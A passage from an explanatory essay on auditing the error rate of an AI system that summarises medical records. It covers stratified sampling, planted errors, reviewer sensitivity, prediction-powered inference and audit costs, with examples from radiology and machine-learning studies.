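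The planted errors should also come from the version under audit. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether a model judge is equally accurate on answers from different AI systems. The measure was sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.18 for answers from one system and 0.53 for answers from another. Using the judge's accuracy on one system to correct the results for both produced a confident conclusion that the better system was worse. Human reviewers may be more consistent, but a company that never measures their accuracy again after an update is assuming that they are.

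### Sampling more of the suspicious summaries

A random sample of 2,000 contains only about 20 errors, too few to learn much about what goes wrong. The automated checker can help, as software did with missed brain bleeds in Stockholm, but most of its flags may be false, as they were for lung nodules in Boston. The company should therefore use the checker to choose which outputs to review, without assuming that every flag is an error.

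Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The company divides the month's output into two groups, or strata, and draws randomly from each. The table assumes perfect reviewers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Serious errors | 7,000 (14%) | 3,000 (0.32%) |
| Reviews | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors in the sample | 140 | about 3 |
| Summaries that each review represents | 50 | 950 |

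The audit finds about 143 errors instead of 20. Dividing 143 by 2,000 would give a rate of 7%, which is far too high because half the sample came from the suspicious 5%. Each group's rate has to count in proportion to the group's size:

error rate = (0.05 × 14%) + (0.95 × 0.32%) = 0.7% + 0.3% = 1.0%

The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, falls from 0.22 percentage points for the simple sample to 0.18. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, the audit confirms about 86 errors, and the standard errors rise to 0.29 and 0.23 points after correcting for the errors reviewers miss. These figures leave out the small uncertainty in the 60% catch rate.

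Reviewers may catch a smaller share of the errors that the checker missed, because those errors are harder to see. If they catch 60% of errors in the flagged group but only 30% in the unflagged group, applying a single correction to both would give an error rate of 0.85% instead of the true 1%. The company should therefore plant both errors that the checker catches and errors that it misses, and correct each group separately.

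The best split depends on the purpose of the audit.

| Flagged and unflagged reviews | Errors found | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 1,900, in proportion to size | 20 | 0.21 |
| 490 and 1,510, the most precise split | 73 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 143 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 and 0 | 280 | No valid estimate |

An equal split works well here because errors are concentrated in a small group, but in other cases it can give a less accurate estimate than a proportional split. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) grouped a language model's exam answers by the model's stated confidence, and most answers fell into a few of the groups. With 200 human checks, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 4.6 percentage points when the checks were split equally among the groups, and by 2.5 when they were split in proportion to group size.

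The split that gives the most precise estimate depends on each group's error rate, which the company doesn't know in the first month. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) therefore uses proportional shares. A company that audits every month could start with an equal split and adjust it using the previous month's results.

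### If nobody checks the unflagged summaries

Reviewing only the flagged group would find the most errors, but the company would underestimate the error rate at 0.7% because it would miss the other 3,000 errors. If, after an update, the checker missed half of the errors it now catches, the flagged group would hold 3,500 errors and the estimate would fall to 0.35%, even though the true rate was still 1%.

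Radiology studies often don't re-read the cases that software didn't flag. In *Utility of Artificial Intelligence Tool as a Prospective Radiology Peer Reviewer*, Rao, Zohrabian and colleagues (2019) ran software on 5,585 head CT scans that radiologists had reported as free of bleeding. The software flagged 28, and three specialists confirmed bleeding in 16. Rao and colleagues reported the radiologists' miss rate as 1.6%, but this is a minimum, because nobody re-read the other 5,557 scans. Topff and colleagues likewise did not re-read the four-fifths of X-rays that their software had not flagged.

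A model judge can also flag nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a deployed judge that caught about a fifth of known failure patterns in AI agents that handle transactions. It concludes that an error rate of zero from such a judge puts no upper limit on the true rate unless people independently check some of the output.

Even 1,000 reviews of unflagged summaries give only a rough estimate. Finding three errors in the sample is compatible with about 600 to 8,300 errors in the whole group. The sample also has a 4% chance of containing no errors. In that case, the standard formula would give an overall error rate of 0.7% with an interval of about 0.6–0.8%, which looks precise but excludes the true rate. The rule of three avoids this by allowing for an error rate of up to 0.3% in the unflagged group.

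### Hidden sources and second reviews

The random, flagged and planted summaries should go to reviewers unlabeled, in one shuffled queue. A reviewer who knows the checker flagged a summary may search it harder than the rest, and the company would then need a different sensitivity for each group. Reviewers also shouldn't know which version or team produced a summary. At Loyola, significant discrepancies rose fivefold after a new tool hid the radiologist's name, though the tool made other changes too.

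A second reviewer should independently check some of the summaries the first reviewer checked. Reviewers differ in strictness, as the three radiologists in Bern did, so if only one person reviews each summary, the company can't tell whether a month's high error rate comes from worse summaries or a stricter reviewer.

Overlapping reviews also provide a check on the planted errors. Suppose two reviewers each examine the same 500 flagged summaries, which contain 70 errors. Each catches 42, and 25 of those are caught by both. If the reviewers miss errors independently, the estimated total is 42 × 42 ÷ 25, or about 71. But reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so they will usually share more catches than this, and the estimate will be too low. With 32 shared catches, it would be about 55.

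*Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages* provides real figures for this calculation. It compared software with radiologists' reports on 4,946 emergency head scans. Both identified bleeding in 205 scans, the reports alone in 33 and the software alone in 29. If their misses were independent, both missed bleeding in about five more scans (33 × 29 ÷ 205). The specialist who checked the results reviewed only disagreements, so could not have found these.

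### Combining many model grades with a few expert grades

So far the checker has only chosen which summaries the experts see. Its grades can also enter the estimate directly, through a method called prediction-powered inference. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, explain how it works. A model grades every item, experts grade a random sample, and the sample shows how far the model's average is off. With a grade of 1 for a serious error and 0 for a sound summary:

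error rate = average model grade on all summaries + average of (expert grade − model grade) on the sample

The checker flags 5% of all summaries. In a random sample of 2,000, it flags 100, of which 86 are sound, and passes 6 that contain errors. The correction is (6 − 86) ÷ 2,000, or −4%, so the estimated error rate is 5% − 4% = 1%. The method gives the right answer on average even though most of the checker's flags are wrong.

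However, the standard error is 0.47 points, more than twice that of the expert grades alone. According to Song and colleagues, when the labelled sample is small, the model's grades make the estimate less precise if their variance is more than twice their covariance with the expert grades. Here the variance is 0.0475 and twice the covariance is 0.013.

A refinement called PPI++ avoids the problem by multiplying the model's grades by whichever weight between 0 and 1 makes the estimate most precise. For this checker the best weight is about 0.14, because about 14% of its flags are right.

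| Source of model grades | Standard error, original method | Standard error, PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Checker that flags 5%, with 14% of flags right | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Better checker that flags 1%, with 70% of flags right | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Both checkers catch 70% of the errors, but the better one raises far fewer false alarms. With PPI++, it makes 2,000 expert reviews about as informative as 3,900, while the original checker adds almost no information.

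Stratifying uses the same information, so the company shouldn't expect to gain from it twice. Koomullil tried eight ways of predicting which grants were for research, and their uncorrected totals ranged from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. Correcting them with the human sample brought all eight within $0.4 billion of each other. But the sample was already stratified by the models' votes, and adding the calibrated predictions narrowed the interval by only 3%.

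Song and colleagues list three assumptions behind the original method:

- The expert sample is a random draw from the same output as the rest.
- Nobody trained the model on the summaries in the audit, because it would then look more accurate on the sample than elsewhere.
- The model has everything it needs to grade every summary.

Later versions relax each of these conditions. For example, one repeatedly trains the model on part of the expert sample and applies it only to the rest.

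Another approach has experts measure the model's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, then uses those rates to correct its overall flag rate. Choi and colleagues tested this with eight language models grading one another's exam answers. The method needed fewer human labels than a random sample in only 6 of 56 pairings on text questions, and in none on questions with images. By their formula, the company's 5% checker would need about ten times as many expert reviews as a random sample. The tests used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so medical summaries would probably be harder.

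### When the expert grades are also wrong

Prediction-powered inference assumes the expert grades are correct. If the company uses the panel-confirmed verdicts of reviewers who miss 40% of errors, the method will produce a precise estimate of 0.6% when the true error rate is 1%.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a second layer of correction to account for reviewer error. Reviewers grade a random sample, and a panel grades part of that sample. A statistical model learns to predict the panel's verdict from the reviewers' grades and the automated score. The panel's verdicts then correct those predictions, and the corrected predictions are used to correct the automated scores for the whole output. In tests on simulated data and Wikipedia comments, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only the items the panel had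 graded.

The method requires every reviewed item to have a known chance of reaching the panel, including items on which the reviewers agreed. The Alberta and Moscow programmes didn't meet this condition, because they rechecked only flagged reports. The company's panel should also examine, say, 100 summaries chosen at random from those in the flagged group that reviewers passed. If sensitivity is 60%, about six will contain an error. Finding 15 would suggest that the planted errors had been too easy to spot.

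### Letting a model choose each review

Some newer methods give every summary its own chance of selection, which rises with a model's uncertainty about it. They then weight each checked summary by the inverse of that chance, so the estimate remains correct on average.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the idea on a system that misread 0.99% of handwritten digits, close to the company's 1%. Combining it with strata made 100 checks as informative as about 900 random ones. With 100 expert labels, Koomullil's version reduced the typical error in the grant total by 42% compared with sampling in proportion to each text's dollar value.

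But the methods can fail when errors are rare and the model is confidently wrong. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) applied its method to 142,404 card payments, 223 of them fraudulent. With about 3,600 labels, the method's 95% intervals contained the true rate 65% of the time, compared with 92% for random sampling. The model had given 39 of the frauds less than a 1% chance of being fraudulent, so the method seldom selected them. Samples with none of these 39 produced estimates that were too low and intervals that were too narrow.

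Giving every item a minimum chance of selection reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since Wu and colleagues already reserved half of their selection probability for uniform sampling. Koomullil found that intervals were unreliable without such a minimum. When serious errors occur at a rate of 1% or below, it is safer to start with two strata and a fixed number of reviews in each.

### Separate channels for learning and judgement

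Users will report some errors. The company should fix and study these, but keep them out of the error rate. Including them would make the rate too high, as voluntary reviews did at MD Anderson.

Engineers should discuss the confirmed errors in meetings that play no part in deciding whether to withdraw the system or how to pay anyone. Otherwise they may keep errors to themselves, as some neuroradiologists did in Atlanta. Reviewers' results on planted errors should also be kept out of those decisions. If ten reviewers see 20 each, one who catches 12 could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 36% to 81%, which is too wide a range to base a bonus on.

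The engineers can use the confirmed errors to improve the checker, but the improved checker should then grade only later months. Otherwise, its use would break the rule against training on audited summaries.

### What the audit costs

| Task | Expert readings a month |
|---|---|
| First reviews | 2,000 |
| Planted errors | 200 |
| Second reviews of flagged summaries | 500 |
| Panel, about 225 summaries read by three doctors | 675 |
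| Total | 3,375 |

At five minutes per reading, this takes about 280 hours, the work of somewhat less than two full-time doctors. At the one-minute average for peer reviews in Bern, it would take 56 hours. Preparing the planted summaries would take extra time.

The audit measures errors but corrects very few, because it confirms fewer than 100 of the month's 10,000. Checking all 50,000 flagged summaries would find about 4,200 errors and take roughly one hour per error found. Checking the other 950,000 would take about 44 hours per error found.

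### Errors that the audit would miss

Suppose one kind of grave error occurs in one summary in 100,000, or ten times a month. The chance that the audit draws at least one and the reviewer catches it is about 11% if the checker flags all ten, and about 0.6% if it flags none. The company can test for errors it has thought of by running the system on purpose-built records, but no affordable random sample will reliably find errors this rare that it hasn't thought of.

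Errors that neither the reviewers nor the panel can recognise are a harder problem, because they don't show up in the results. If 2,000 of the 10,000 errors were of this kind, the audit would report an error rate of 0.8%, with an interval that looked normal. Planted errors wouldn't reveal the underestimate, because somebody had to recognise an error before planting it. Adding more model checkers may not help much either. In Koomullil's study, all three language models disagreed with the human verdict on 3.8% of the texts, compared with the 0.2% expected if their mistakes were independent.

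In the UK audit of emergency scans, comparing reports with what surgeons found revealed far more mismatches than re-reading the scans did. The company could similarly follow a random sample of patients for several months and check whether anything in their later care contradicts the summary.
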